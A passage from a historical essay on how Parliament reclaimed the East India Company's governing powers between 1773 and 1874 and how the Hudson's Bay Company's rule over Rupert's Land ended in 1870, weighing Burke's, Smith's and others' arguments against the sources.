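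The wording did change, but this is weaker evidence than she suggests. The Company could claim rights under its charter without claiming to be sovereign, and the later petition still relied on the charter and on English law. Clive's speech of 1769 is stronger evidence, because he called the Company sovereign without mentioning any grant.

The Company also benefited from leaving the question of who owned Bengal vague. During the inquiry of 1767, members of Parliament had trouble answering it, because the Mughal emperor had granted the diwani and the Crown had not. One historian whom Srivastava cites calls the Company "deliberately ambiguous" about it. The Company could use the emperor's grant in London to keep the British government away from the revenue, while its army allowed it to ignore the emperor in India.

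### The Nawab of the Carnatic's suit

The Company also benefited from this ambiguity when the Nawab of the Carnatic sued it and the Court of Chancery dismissed the suit as a dispute between two sovereigns. Assaf quotes the law report of 1791, which describes the power the Company exercised on such occasions as "in fact that of a state".

The court treated the Company as a sovereign in its own right, so an English judge could not ask whether it had exceeded its instructions, as he could have if its power had been merely delegated. Yet Parliament had resolved in 1773 that the Company's military and civil powers belonged to the British state.

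Grotius had argued that a company could enforce the law itself where no judge could hear the case. The Nawab brought his case before a court in London, but the Company persuaded the judges that the court lacked jurisdiction. A ruler with a grievance against another sovereign could still negotiate or go to war, but by 1800 the Company's army was larger than Britain's.

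## How Parliament took India from the Company, 1773 to 1874

### The crisis of 1772

By 1772 the English East India Company was collecting the taxes of Bengal but could not pay its bills. It had fought costly wars, its officials had enriched themselves at its expense, and Dutch smugglers had taken over its tea trade in America. It had to ask ministers to excuse its annual payment to the government.

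Ministers could hardly let the Company go bankrupt. The historian William Dalrymple, in an essay in DT Next, calls its stock a pillar of British public finance and its solvency a matter of state. Indian revenue also reached Britain mainly through the Company's monopoly. Bankruptcy would have left an army and a tax system in Bengal with nobody in London responsible for them.

The prime minister, Lord North, audited the Company and offered it a loan, which *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* puts at £1.5 million. In exchange, Parliament would install a governor-general in Bengal. The Company had borrowed from the government before without accepting supervision, and its directors petitioned against this attack on their "sacred rights".

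The directors fought hardest to keep control of appointments in India, because London was so far away that the officials there would in effect decide on war. They said they would rather refuse the loan than accept the terms. The threat was risky for an insolvent company, but North needed the Company to survive. He left its monopoly alone and did not press the question of who owned Bengal, even though Parliament had just resolved that the Company's powers belonged to the state.

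### What the Regulating Act changed

*Speeches and Documents on Indian Policy* (Keith, 1922) reprints most of the Regulating Act of 1773. The act named the first governor-general, Warren Hastings, and his four councillors for five-year terms. It gave them some authority over the Company's governments at Madras and Bombay. When letters arrived from India, the directors had fourteen days to give ministers copies of anything that concerned revenue, war or government.

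Parliament also acted against corruption. From August 1774, it barred officials from accepting presents from Indian rulers. An offender forfeited double the present's value, half to the Company and half to the informer. The governor-general, his councillors and the judges could not trade on their own account.

The king appointed four judges to a new Supreme Court in Calcutta, which could try British subjects and anyone who worked for the Company. Officials could also face trial in London for crimes against Indians. Earlier laws had allowed this, but according to the act they had failed because it was hard to prove in England what someone had done in India. Judges in Calcutta would now question witnesses in open court, through sworn interpreters, and send the testimony to London on sealed parchment. The London court had to treat it as if the witness had appeared in person.

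This was a sensible answer to the problem of distance, but the rest of the act worked badly. Hastings had one vote in a council of five, and a hostile majority obstructed him until one of its members died in 1776 and left him with the casting vote. Parliament had also not defined the boundary between the council's authority and the court's, so the two clashed, as ibiblio's *Hastings's Administration* explains. According to Banglapedia's *Pitt's India Act, 1784*, corruption stayed as rampant as before.

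The court's treatment of one Indian witness may have discouraged others. Nandakumar, a high-ranking Bengali, was giving evidence against Hastings when the judges had him hanged on a separate charge under a British statute. Edmund Burke, the member of Parliament who later led the prosecution of Hastings, said the judges had applied the statute retrospectively, and claimed that no Indian had complained about a governor since. Burke was not neutral, but his explanation that the hanging deterred complaints is easy to believe.

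Ministers could now read the Company's letters, but the act gave them no power to rewrite the replies. They also depended on officials in India to report honestly. Burke said in 1783 that the officials deliberately withheld at least half of the most important papers.

### Shareholders against the House of Commons

In 1782 the House of Commons tried to remove Hastings, mainly because of his treatment of the raja of Benares, but it could only ask the Company's directors to recall him. They agreed in August, but the shareholders ordered them to rescind the decision. In October the directors obeyed, saying that Hastings was too valuable to lose at such a critical time. He had recently gained ground in a war against the Marathas, the strongest power in central India.

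Burke described the episode in a speech of 1 December 1783, which Project Gutenberg reproduces. He said the shareholders had overruled both the House and their own directors without looking at a single document. He thought they did so because there was more money to be made from Company business in India than from dividends. The stock that a director had to own was worth about £2,500 and paid about £160 a year, while a director's son in Bengal could sell one Company contract for £40,000, equal to 250 years of dividends on that stock.

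On these figures, a rich man with relatives in India would buy stock for the vote rather than the income, and use the vote to protect officials who could make his family's fortune. The employees in India now controlled the people who were supposed to supervise them. Burke was generalising from the worst cases, and many small investors must have wanted only their dividends. But the vote of 1782 is hard to explain if most of the active shareholders were trying to keep their officials honest.

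The Company also had supporters in Parliament. In 1693 investigators found that it had used its own shares to bribe politicians. Later it supported sympathetic candidates, and many members of Parliament owned its stock. Some recent accounts say a quarter of members did, while Dalrymple's article in The New York Times says about 40 per cent, a figure that Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* repeats.

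Dalrymple's article gives no date for the 40 per cent, but another of its figures suggests that he was counting over a long period. He writes that about one member in twenty sat on the Company's board. That would be about 28 of the 558 members the House of Commons had for most of the eighteenth century, but the Company had only 24 directors, so the figure makes sense only if it combines several Parliaments. If the 40 per cent does too, a quarter could still be right for any single year. Neither number is reliable enough to use for the votes of 1773 or 1783, so it is safest to say that stockholders were a large minority.

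A member's ownership of Company stock also does not show how he voted. The Commons passed the Regulating Act over the directors' protests, and in 1782 it demanded Hastings's recall. The Company ignored that resolution, and it could soften and delay laws, but it could not stop Parliament from returning to the subject.

### Burke's case for revoking the charter

Burke gave his 1783 speech in support of a bill from Charles James Fox, one of the leaders of the government. Fox wanted to transfer control of India from the directors and shareholders to commissioners who would answer to Parliament. His opponents said this would violate the Company's chartered rights.

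Burke had once defended the Company against ministers on just this ground. He now argued that people were confusing two kinds of charter. Magna Carta limited power and protected everyone's rights, whereas the Company's charter created power and took away other people's right to trade. His argument had four premises:

1. Nobody has a natural right to rule other people or to exclude them from a trade. Such powers are artificial, and their holders must ultimately use them for the benefit of the people affected.
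2. A power that someone holds for the benefit of others is a trust. The holder must account for it, and loses it if he uses it for substantially different purposes.
3. The Company received its power from Parliament, so it must account to Parliament.
4. The Company has abused its power.

If all four are true, Parliament may take the power back. Burke set a high standard for the fourth. He would not touch the charter unless the abuse affected something important, was serious in itself, had become habitual, and could not be cured while the Company kept its existing constitution.

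The first two conditions were easy to meet, since he estimated that the Company ruled thirty million people. To show that the abuse was habitual, he claimed that the Company had broken every treaty it had made and ruined every Indian prince who trusted it. He offered to prove this from committee reports, but such sweeping claims invite disbelief, and a long list of broken treaties would have been enough. For the last condition, he relied on the shareholders' behaviour in 1782, when they overruled their own directors to protect an official. This was probably his best evidence, because such a body was unlikely to reform itself.

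The third premise has an obvious weakness, since the Mughal emperor, not Parliament, had granted the Company the right to tax Bengal. Burke answered this objection in 1788, at the opening of Hastings's trial, by arguing that the Company could hold an office under the emperor only because an English charter had made it a legal body. He added that by accepting the office, the Company had taken on a duty to protect the laws and customs of the people of Bengal, and that this duty survived the collapse of the emperor's power.

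### The Company's claim to its property

The directors replied that Fox's bill would confiscate private property. They said in their petition that it would destroy their constitution, seize their possessions and have their trade carried on at their risk but without their consent. In 1773 they had also appealed to "the public faith of the Nation". They reasoned that Parliament had sold the Company its privileges, investors had relied on the sale, and nobody would trust a government again if it took back what it had sold. Opponents of the bill similarly warned that it would damage the national credit.

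Burke admitted that the Company had paid for its charter honestly and more than once. But he said Parliament had sold "our authority, not our control", because it had no right to sell its duties. If he was wrong about that, he argued, Parliament had sold the lives of millions of people for money, which was an even stronger reason to intervene.

Burke was surely right about the power to govern. The people of Bengal were not party to the sale, so it could not extinguish their claims. The directors had a better case about ships, warehouses and the value of shares, which investors had bought in good faith. A government could respect both claims by taking over the Company's political powers and compensating its shareholders, which is roughly what Britain eventually did.

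The House of Lords defeated Fox's bill. Many opponents had focused more on patronage than on India, because the new commissioners would control thousands of valuable jobs and might use them to keep Fox's party in office.

### Adam Smith's argument about merchants

Burke would not argue that merchants as a class were unfit to govern. He said he had known merchants with the abilities of statesmen, and statesmen with the minds of pedlars. Adam Smith had made that argument in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), and it did not depend on anyone's bad character.

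Smith reasoned that a ruler lives on taxes and so gains when his subjects produce more and sell it at a good price, which means he should want as many buyers as possible to compete for their goods. A merchant with a monopoly wants to keep other buyers out so that he can buy those same goods cheaply. A company that is both ruler and merchant therefore has opposed interests. Smith thought such a company would act like a merchant and use its power as a ruler to help its trade.

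Even a company with large tax revenue might not start to think like a ruler, because it can gain more by underpaying producers than it loses in tax. To use invented figures, suppose a piece of Bengal cloth would sell for 10 rupees in an open market and the Company takes a fifth of the price as tax. If the Company pays 10 rupees, it gets 2 back, so the cloth costs it 8. If it drives away other buyers and pays only 6 rupees, it gets 1.20 back, so the cloth costs it 4.80. The Company saves 3.20 rupees a piece, and the weaver's income after tax falls from 8 rupees to 4.80.

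The policy would hurt the Company only if weavers gave up weaving, which might take years. Smith noticed that officials in India had even less reason to worry, because they meant to make a fortune and go home, and what happened to the country afterwards would make no difference to them.

The two arguments suggest different remedies. If Burke was right, Parliament needed to find a better trustee and watch it carefully, but Smith's argument implied that supervision would not be enough while the same body both governed and traded.

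### Pitt's India Act

William Pitt, the next prime minister, chose to supervise the directors through a Board of Control, a government department with six commissioners, which his India Act of 1784 created. Burke had already ridiculed this kind of plan in his speech on Fox's bill, comparing it to making a wolf the guardian of the sheep and fitting it with a muzzle that let it open its jaws only an inch or two.

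The directors had to submit almost every letter about government, war or revenue to the Board before sending it to India. The Board had fourteen days to approve or change it. The directors could ask the Board to reconsider its changes, but they had to send its final version. If they failed to produce a letter when the Board asked for one, the Board could write its own and require them to send it.

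On matters of war and peace, the Board could send secret orders to a committee of no more than three directors, who forwarded them to India without telling the other directors. Officials there had to obey the orders as if they came from all the directors. A minister could therefore start a war in the Company's name without the knowledge of most of its directors.

Pitt's act also corrected several faults in the Regulating Act. The king could now recall any official in India without a request from the directors. Shareholders, who had overturned the directors' decision to recall Hastings, could no longer overturn a decision once the Board had approved it. The governor-general had a smaller council and a casting vote.

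But the directors kept the right to appoint most officials, which they had defended stubbornly in 1773, and the Board could not appoint anyone in the Company's service. This made the plan much easier for the Company to accept than Fox's and eased fears that ministers would use Indian jobs to reward their supporters.

### The trial of Warren Hastings

Hastings left India in 1785, and the Company's directors unanimously thanked him for his long and faithful service. In February 1786, Burke opened an inquiry in the House of Commons, which went on to impeach Hastings, meaning that it prosecuted him before the House of Lords. The trial began in Westminster Hall on 13 February 1788, with about 170 lords present and tickets selling for as much as £50.

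Two of the episodes Burke had denounced concerned money. The raja of Benares paid the Company about £260,000 a year, punctually according to Burke. Hastings demanded more and, when he thought the raja was evading him, decided to fine him £400,000 or £500,000. The raja lost his throne and the Company ended up in another war. According to Burke, the Company collected nothing.

The other victims were the mother and grandmother of the nawab of Oudh. The Company had guaranteed the property that the previous nawab left in their care for his large household. It then accused them of rebellion, sent troops to their palace and imprisoned their stewards to find out where the treasure was. In both cases the Company was short of money. Hastings wrote that he had seen a "political necessity" for making the raja of Benares help relieve the Company's needs.

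In his legal defence, Hastings said he was not enough of a lawyer to know whether an Act of Parliament had given him sovereign power over Benares. He argued that the Company had acquired that power under Mughal law and custom, and that he had only enforced the rights that came with it. Burke replied that nobody could have given Hastings unlimited power, because no legitimate government had such power to give. He applied this to the Mughal emperor as well as to Parliament, because he did not accept that Asians lived under a lower standard of justice.

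The trial lasted seven years, and the Lords acquitted Hastings on 23 April 1795. Burke had expected the acquittal, which he blamed on corruption and the Company's connections in Parliament. Keith, who admired Hastings, considers the verdict just but thinks the charges were serious enough to require a trial. He also thinks the delays proved that impeachment had become unfit for modern use.

*Corporate Sovereign Awakening* credits the trial with publicising the Company's violence and preparing the way for more regulation. It certainly established that a governor might have to explain in London how he had treated Indians. But the most important reform, Pitt's act, came four years before the trial opened. The trial was also a weak deterrent, because Hastings endured years of anxiety but was acquitted. The Company itself was never on trial. According to Dalrymple, Lord Thurlow, who presided, remarked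 that corporations "have neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned".

### Wellesley and the ban on conquest

Pitt's act declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". It barred the governor-general and his council from starting a war without express orders from the directors or their secret committee, unless an enemy had attacked, or was preparing to attack, the British in India or a ruler whom the Company had promised to defend.

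For some years it was unclear how much the law would restrain governors-general. Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786, fought Tipu Sultan of Mysore and took territory from him in 1792. His successor, Sir John Shore, followed the law so strictly that he let the Marathas defeat the Nizam of Hyderabad, a friendly ruler, in 1795.

Lord Wellesley, who arrived in 1798, took the opposite course. In 1799 his forces attacked Mysore on the ground that its ruler, Tipu, had fallen under French influence, and they killed Tipu. Wellesley put a dependent ruler on the throne there, took over the Carnatic, and forced the nawab of Oudh to give up valuable territory. Between 1802 and 1804 he fought the main Maratha rulers and imposed terms on most of them. By Dalrymple's figures, the Company's army had about 200,000 men by 1803, roughly twice as many as the British army.

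The clause failed partly because of its exception. The governor-general judged for himself whether an enemy was preparing to attack, and the directors learned his reasons months later. Britain was at war with France, so he could portray almost any ruler with French advisers as a threat. Alliances widened the exception, because each time the Company promised to defend another ruler, it gained another frontier where an attack would justify war.

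The clause also restrained only officials in India. Ministers could still authorise a conquest through the secret committee, and Wellesley had what Keith calls the directors' "doubtful approval". The directors turned against him after several years of war and arranged his recall in 1805, but by then he had conquered most of what he wanted, and the Company kept much of it.

Expansion was not inevitable, although Keith's remark that the facts were too strong for Parliament's policy makes it sound so. Shore had avoided it, and so did Sir George Barlow, who took charge soon after Wellesley left. But Barlow secured peace with the Marathas by leaving the neighbouring Rajput states at their mercy, and the policy of restraint lasted only as long as the people in office wanted it to. In 1817 another governor-general, the Marquess of Hastings (no relation of Warren), went to war with the Marathas again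 and broke their power.

### Twenty years at a time

Parliament found it easier to take away the Company's privileges when its charter came up for renewal. In 1793 it renewed the Company's monopoly for twenty years, after which, according to vLex's *East India Company Act 1793*, Parliament could end it on three years' notice. These deadlines regularly let ministers inspect the Company and change its terms, and the Company had to prove its usefulness each time.

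| Year | What the Company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 | Very little | Its trade monopoly and its government of India, for twenty years |
| 1813 | Its trade monopoly, except in tea | Its government of India, for twenty years |
| 1833 | The right to trade at all | Its government of India, as an agent of the British state |
| 1853 | Its control of civil service appointments, which Parliament opened to competition | Its government of India, with no fixed end date |

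In 1813 Lord Grenville proposed that the Crown should govern India directly. Parliament refused, which Keith attributes to its reluctance to deal with patronage, the issue that had also hurt Fox's bill. A House of Commons committee had reported in 1812 that Company rule was, on the whole, good for Indians, apparently without considering Indians' own views.

The act of 1833 went much further. It ended the Company's trade completely, gave the governor-general and his council sole power to make laws for British India, and allowed British subjects to settle there freely. Before it passed, another committee had declared that the interests of Indians should come first where they conflicted with those of Europeans.

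This came close to the remedy Smith's argument implied, because taxes became the Company's main income and it no longer had cloth or tea to buy cheaply. It offers a rough test of his theory. If the merchant's interest had been the main cause of conquest, conquest should have slowed after 1833. Instead the Company invaded Afghanistan in 1838 and suffered a disastrous defeat. It annexed Sind in 1843, which Keith thought inadequately justified, and the Punjab in 1849. Lord Dalhousie, governor-general until 1856, also took over states whose rulers died without a legitimate heir.

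Smith may have been right about prices and monopolies, which were his main subject. But a government that depended on land revenue had reason to want more land. British ministers had also controlled the Company's policy since 1784, so its directors were not solely responsible for these wars.

### The rebellion and the Crown

Dalhousie left India in 1856, very satisfied with his work. In 1857 the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and part of the civilian population joined the rebellion. Keith, who calls the Company's administration efficient and improving, concludes that it had lost touch with Indian opinion.

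The directors petitioned Parliament in February 1858 to let the Company continue, but they no longer had much to bargain with. In 1773 ministers had needed a solvent company to bring Indian revenue to Britain. By 1858 the Company had no trade, and its army had just rebelled. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, dismissed the petition. That year's Government of India Act made the Crown directly responsible for India, and Queen Victoria announced the change to its princes and people on 1 November.

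The army passed to the Crown and the Company's navy ceased to exist. Otherwise the change was smaller than it looked, because British ministers had been able to dictate the Company's orders for more than seventy years and the Crown took over the administration the Company had built. It also took over the Company's sources of income. According to Dalrymple, about a sixth of British India's revenue came from narcotics by the 1860s, mostly from the opium business the Company had developed.

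The new government stopped annexing Indian states, which had been one of the grievances behind the rebellion. But Indians had not elected it, just as they had not elected the Company. Officials thought the rebellion had shown the need for a strong government, so the legislative councils of 1861 could not challenge the executive. In 1909 the British government still denied that it meant to introduce parliamentary government in India. Keith dates the start of a decisive Indian share in power to the 1920 elections, and even then Britain kept the final say.

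The shareholders did much better. When Parliament ended the Company's trade in 1833, it replaced their uncertain profits with a fixed annual dividend paid by the Indian treasury. They kept receiving it after the Company stopped governing in 1858, until the government bought out their stock and dissolved the Company in 1874. Burke had lost the vote in 1783, but Parliament had finally revoked the trust. It had also honoured the directors' claim to property, and Indian taxpayers paid most of the cost of both.

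## The Hudson's Bay Company, 1670 to 1870

From 1670 the Hudson's Bay Company had the right to make war on any non-Christian people near its forts. It claimed all of Rupert's Land, the region whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay. Yet for long periods it used little force against the people who lived there, which makes it a useful contrast with the two East India companies.

### Why the company rarely fought

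The fur trade explains most of the difference. The company's employees lived in a few posts, mostly on the shore of the bay for the first century, and bought furs that Indigenous hunters had trapped inland. Each post had a small staff, who often relied on their neighbours for food as well as furs.

Conquest would have gained the company very little. Coen could seize the nutmeg groves of Banda and hand them to settlers, but beaver lived all over the northern forests, and the company needed people who knew the country to catch them. Hunters it threatened could stay away from its posts or sell to French traders from Montreal. Rupert's Land also had nothing like the land revenue of Bengal, where millions of farmers already paid taxes to a ruler whom a company could replace. The company would have had to fund an army from the fur trade, which the fighting would have disrupted.

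The company did not have an army. In February 1815 it feared an attack on a new settlement at Red River, in what is now Manitoba, and its governor, Joseph Berens, asked the British government for a few of the soldiers stationed in Canada. He explained that the company "have not the means of affording this species of protection". The colonial secretary passed the request to the commander in Canada, but warned him to do nothing that might favour the company in its dispute with rival traders.

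The company had few armed men and little to gain from using them, so its record in these years doesn't show that it was kinder than the others, or how it would have treated people it could profitably conquer. Its monopoly could also do harm without soldiers. Where it was the only buyer, a hunter who needed its ammunition had to accept its price for furs.

The company was also careless about land. Miles Macdonell, the first governor of the Red River settlement, wrote in July 1813, about a year after he arrived, that he was still "at a loss in what manner to make a purchase from the natives". He expected a small annual present to satisfy them. But the company's conflict with a commercial rival is the best reason to doubt its restraint.

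### The Pemmican Proclamation

The Hudson's Bay Company's rival was the North West Company, a partnership of Montreal traders with no charter. Its canoe crews travelled far west each year and lived on pemmican, dried buffalo meat pounded with fat. They bought much of it around Red River from the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, many of whom hunted buffalo for a living.

In 1811 the Hudson's Bay Company granted a large tract of this country to Lord Selkirk, a Scottish earl who owned shares in it. He began settling landless Scottish farmers there the following year. The colony lay across the North West Company's supply route, and the two companies disagreed about whether the colony had any right to exist.

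On 8 January 1814, Macdonell banned anyone from taking food out of the colony's territory for a year. As The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Pemmican Proclamation* explains, he said he needed the food for settlers due to arrive that summer. The ban applied to both companies, but the North West Company thought Macdonell's real purpose was to starve its canoe crews. Six months later he also banned hunters from chasing buffalo on horseback. This second order hurt the Métis, but the North West Company supported it.

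Macdonell's stated reason may well have been sincere, because the colony was short of food and governments often ban food exports in a shortage. But his government owed its authority to the Hudson's Bay Company, and his order cut off supplies to a competitor, the North West Company. The North West Company had no reason to trust his government, and the nearest courts it did trust were in Canada, a long canoe journey away.

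Some of the land's earlier inhabitants rejected the colony's claims altogether. Library and Archives Canada's *Chief Grandes Oreilles' speech, 1814* says that a chief of the Saulteaux, an Indigenous nation living near the settlement, resented the presumption of the "land workers". It adds that the rivalry forced First Nations to take sides.

The North West Company had some public authority of its own, since one of its principal agents was a magistrate for the region. Each company could therefore claim to be enforcing the law against the other. In June 1815 Macdonell surrendered to representatives of the North West Company, who took him to Montreal to face charges of illegally confiscating pemmican, but the case never came to trial.

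### Seven Oaks

By 1816 the two sides were seizing each other's posts. Selkirk's men captured the North West Company's post at the forks of the Red and Assiniboine rivers and sent the man in charge to Hudson Bay as a prisoner. Around 1 June a North West party plundered Brandon House, a Hudson's Bay Company post to the west. On 10 June Robert Semple, who had replaced Macdonell as governor, ordered his men to pull down the captured post. They floated the best timber to his own fort.

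The North West Company then sent sixty or seventy armed men, most of them Métis, to take two carts of pemmican past the colony to the company's canoes. Cuthbert Grant, a Métis company clerk, commanded them, with orders to keep well away from Semple's fort. On the afternoon of 19 June, Semple told a local man that he had a paper to read to Grant's men, and that afterwards "if they choose to kill me, they may".

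When his lookouts saw horsemen crossing the plain, Semple went out to meet them with twenty to thirty men. The Métis surrounded his party at Seven Oaks. One of them rode up and demanded their fort back, and Semple grabbed the man's gun or his bridle. The fight that followed lasted no more than a quarter of an hour. Semple and about twenty of his men died, while Grant's party lost one man.

William Coltman, whom the governor of Lower Canada sent to investigate, concluded that Semple's side had fired first. Five witnesses, including Grant, told him so. All five had fought on the Métis side, but two had since submitted to Selkirk and were working for his colony or living under its protection, which gave them some reason to say the opposite. Only one survivor of Semple's party swore that the Métis fired first, and Coltman found several other errors in his testimony.

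Coltman thought neither side had planned to fight that day, but he was sure that some of Grant's men had killed the wounded. He also found that the North West partner who sent them intended to starve the colonists out of the country. After the fight, Grant forced the remaining colonists to give up their fort and leave by threatening a general massacre.

Canadian history books called Seven Oaks a massacre until about 1990. Historians such as Lyle Dick then went back to Coltman's report and began to call Seven Oaks a battle, according to the Gabriel Dumont Institute. Library and Archives Canada summarises Dick's argument that the older version helped English-speaking Canadians justify taking Métis land. "Massacre" fairly describes the killing of the wounded but is misleading for the fight itself, which Semple's men probably started.

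### Coltman's inquiry and the merger of 1821

Selkirk retaliated by seizing Fort William, the North West Company's headquarters on Lake Superior. In October 1816 the governor of Lower Canada appointed the Quebec merchant Coltman and the lawyer John Fletcher to investigate the whole conflict. It was too late in the year to travel, so Coltman did not reach Red River until the summer of 1817, a year after the battle.

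William Coltman carried orders from London to arrest Selkirk, stop the fighting and make both companies return what they had taken. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Coltman, William Bacheler*, he arrested Selkirk, set bail at £6,000 and worked twelve hours a day taking statements.

In his report of June 1818, Coltman condemned both companies for using violence but was harshest about the North West Company's "system of intimidation and violence". He also doubted that Selkirk's colony had a sound legal basis. The Manitoba Historical Society's *Memorable Manitobans* notes that Coltman's own firms had supplied the fur trade and that both sides had expected him to be sympathetic. Selkirk's supporters feared that North West partners had influenced Coltman. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography describes their fears as partly justified but the report as thorough and fairly impartial.

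The inquiry did little to stop the violence at first, though its conciliatory tone may have made a merger easier. Selkirk's death in 1820 removed another obstacle. The two companies merged in 1821 under the Hudson's Bay Company's name, and the British government gave it a twenty-one-year exclusive licence to trade in the lands beyond Rupert's Land.

The companies had seized each other's forts and killed each other's men, and together they now held a larger monopoly than the Hudson's Bay Company's charter had given it. The government had practical reasons to accept this, since the merger left the companies nothing to fight over and Britain did not have to keep an army in the interior. Much of the harm fell on Indigenous hunters and Métis suppliers, who could no longer take their furs and pemmican to a competing buyer.

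### The Sayer trial

The merged company governed Red River through an appointed council and a court, both of which derived from its own authority. But it struggled to stop Métis traders from dealing in furs without its permission. In 1849 John Ballenden, its senior officer there, arrested Pierre Guillaume Sayer and three other Métis as they were about to leave to trade at Lake Manitoba.

The trial opened on 17 May. The settlement's governor sat on the bench with the company's chief legal officer and three magistrates. According to the Gabriel Dumont Institute's *The Sayer Trial at Red River 1849*, one of the magistrates was Cuthbert Grant, who had led the Métis at Seven Oaks.

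About 300 armed Métis gathered outside the court. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Sayer Trial*, a committee led them, and its members included Louis Riel, father of the Louis Riel who led the resistance of 1869. Inside, a jury of seven English speakers and five French speakers heard proof that Sayer had broken the company's monopoly, but also heard that the company itself had encouraged travelling traders in the border regions.

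The jury found Sayer guilty but recommended mercy, because he had believed that the Métis could trade freely. Ballenden agreed, and Sayer walked out without a penalty. The company also dropped the charges against the other three. The crowd shouted "Le commerce est libre!" ("Trade is free!").

Legally this was wrong, since the court had just upheld the monopoly. But the historian W. L. Morton, in *Sayer, Pierre Guillaume*, writes that the company stopped trying to enforce it and began to compete aggressively with the free traders. When the settlement's council discussed the trial two weeks later, the columnist Bruce Cherney writes, the council acknowledged free trade as an established fact. The monopoly did not legally expire for another twenty years, according to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains.

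Evidence that the company had encouraged some traders gave the jury an honest reason to be lenient, so the armed crowd may not have decided the verdict. But the crowd helps explain why the company never prosecuted again. To punish another trader, it would have needed enough armed men to face 300 of his neighbours, and a few bundles of furs were not worth that. It could still outbid the free traders without soldiers, though this cost money.

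### The sale of Rupert's Land

In 1857 a committee of the British House of Commons reviewed the company's rule. Wardhaugh and Ferguson, in *Resisting Canada's Will*, write that members questioned the company about its commercial practices and its failure to promote settlement or support schools. The committee also considered a petition from 575 people at Red River, who complained of limits on their rights to own land, sell crops and trade. The petitioners argued that legal authority over the region belonged to the Crown rather than the company.

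The committee recommended renewing the company's trading licence only in part. It wanted the company to cede the land best suited to farming, Red River and the North Saskatchewan valley, to the Province of Canada. Little happened until several colonies united as the Dominion of Canada in 1867 and the new government pressed to expand westward.

The UK Parliament's *Rupert's Land Act, 1868* let the company surrender its powers to the Queen so that she could transfer the territory to Canada. The Act covered all powers "granted or purported to be granted" by the charter of 1670. This wording let Parliament end the company's rule without deciding whether Charles II had the right to create it. The Act ended the company's powers of government but let it go on trading, and it barred any charge on the British treasury.

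The Privy Council's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory Order* of June 1870 contains the final terms. Canada paid the company £300,000 and let it keep its posts and up to 50,000 acres around them. For fifty years, the company could also claim a twentieth of any land Canada opened for settlement in the Fertile Belt, the farming country between the American border and the North Saskatchewan River.

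If Canada set out 20,000 acres for settlers, for example, the company could claim 1,000 of them and would owe at most $80 towards the survey. Each railway or road Canada then built nearby would make those acres more valuable. The company, which had done little to promote settlement while it governed, would now profit from every new farming district.

Another clause transferred all responsibility for Indigenous compensation claims from the company to Canada. Alexander Mackenzie, the leader of the Canadian opposition, called the payment "reprehensible" because he thought Canada already owned the land. His objection did not account for the claims of the Indigenous nations, which were older than Canada's or the company's.

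### The Red River resistance

About twelve thousand people lived at Red River, most of them Métis, and nobody had consulted them about the sale. Canada's plan gave a lieutenant-governor almost complete power over them and offered no elected assembly. In the summer of 1869, before the transfer, Canadian surveyors began marking out 800-acre farms across land that people already occupied.

Métis leaders formed a committee and forbade the new lieutenant-governor, William McDougall, to enter without its permission. When he tried, armed Métis turned him back at the American border. On 2 November they occupied Upper Fort Garry, the company's headquarters at Red River. The company's governor there, William MacTavish, was seriously ill and could do little to stop them.

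Canada refused to complete the purchase while the territory was in revolt. The company had signed the deed of surrender on 19 November, but the Queen did not accept it until the following June. McDougall, still in American territory, assumed the transfer had gone ahead and on 1 December proclaimed himself in charge. He had no authority to do so and hardly any support.

On 8 December the rebels answered with their own proclamation, reprinted in Manitoba Pageant's *Declaration of the People of Rupert's Land and the North-West* (1964). Its signatories, John Bruce and the younger Louis Riel, said they had obeyed the company out of necessity because no other government existed. The company had then handed them to Canada through "transactions with which the people were considered unworthy to be made acquainted". They argued that the company, by abandoning them without their consent, had released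 them from any allegiance and left them free to form a provisional government.

The company's rule had not yet legally ended, so the declaration was premature. But a very similar argument worried John A. Macdonald, the Canadian prime minister. In a letter that reached McDougall too late, he had warned that if order broke down, it would show that Red River had "no legal government", and that its residents could then set up their own under the law of nations.

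The provisional government had a weaker claim to speak for the whole of Rupert's Land. Its members came from one settlement, and Wardhaugh and Ferguson leave open whether most people there supported it. It also jailed opponents and, on 4 March 1870, executed one of them, Thomas Scott. The execution outraged Protestants in Ontario and damaged Riel's reputation for the rest of his life.

Its political demands were moderate, however. The first list, which survives as the *Métis Bill of Rights*, began with the right to elect a legislature and included a requirement that the people's representatives approve any Canadian law specific to the territory before it could bind them. Later lists included demands for provincial status and equal treatment for French and English. Canada sent a commissioner, Donald Smith, to help arrange negotiations, although he was a senior official of the Hudson's Bay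 Company.

Three delegates from Red River went to Ottawa in April, and two of them spent a week in police custody over Scott's death. The negotiations produced the Manitoba Act, which created a province with its own legislature and members in the Canadian parliament. Canada insisted on keeping control of public land but set aside 1.4 million acres for the Métis as compensation. The province came into being on 15 July 1870, the day Rupert's Land became part of Canada.

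The people of Red River had won much more than Canada first offered, but they had no way to make Canada keep its promises. Canada sent 1,200 British and Canadian troops that summer, and Riel went into hiding. Canada also controlled the distribution of the Métis land. Many Métis moved further west during the 1870s, and people still dispute whether Canada distributed the land fairly.

Canada still had to make treaties with the First Nations. Under the first two, signed in 1871, a family of five was to receive 160 acres of reserve land and $15 a year. The Hudson's Bay Company continued to trade in furs, and until 1920 it could claim one-twentieth of the farmland.

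## Why states took these powers back

By 1870 Britain had given up privateering by treaty and taken over the government of India, and Canada had bought out the Hudson's Bay Company's right to govern. But in 1881 Britain chartered a new company to rule part of Borneo, and by 1890 British and German companies had charters to govern large parts of Africa. Scholars have based their explanations of the decline of private sovereign power mostly on the older cases, so the later companies are a useful test of those explanations.

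### Governments that had to answer for others

Thomson argues that rulers licensed private violence for profit and deniability, then stopped because other governments held them responsible for people they could not control. Her claim would be doubtful if governments had usually withdrawn these powers without foreign pressure, or had left them in place for generations despite foreign complaints.

Privateering drew governments into disputes with one another. When a British privateer attacked a Prussian subject's ship, Frederick the Great seized money he had borrowed from English lenders and used the interest to pay the injured merchants. In 1793 the French minister in Charleston recruited Americans as privateers to attack British shipping. Britain protested, and Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, accepted that the United States should pay for three captured ships. Congress banned such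 recruitment the following year.

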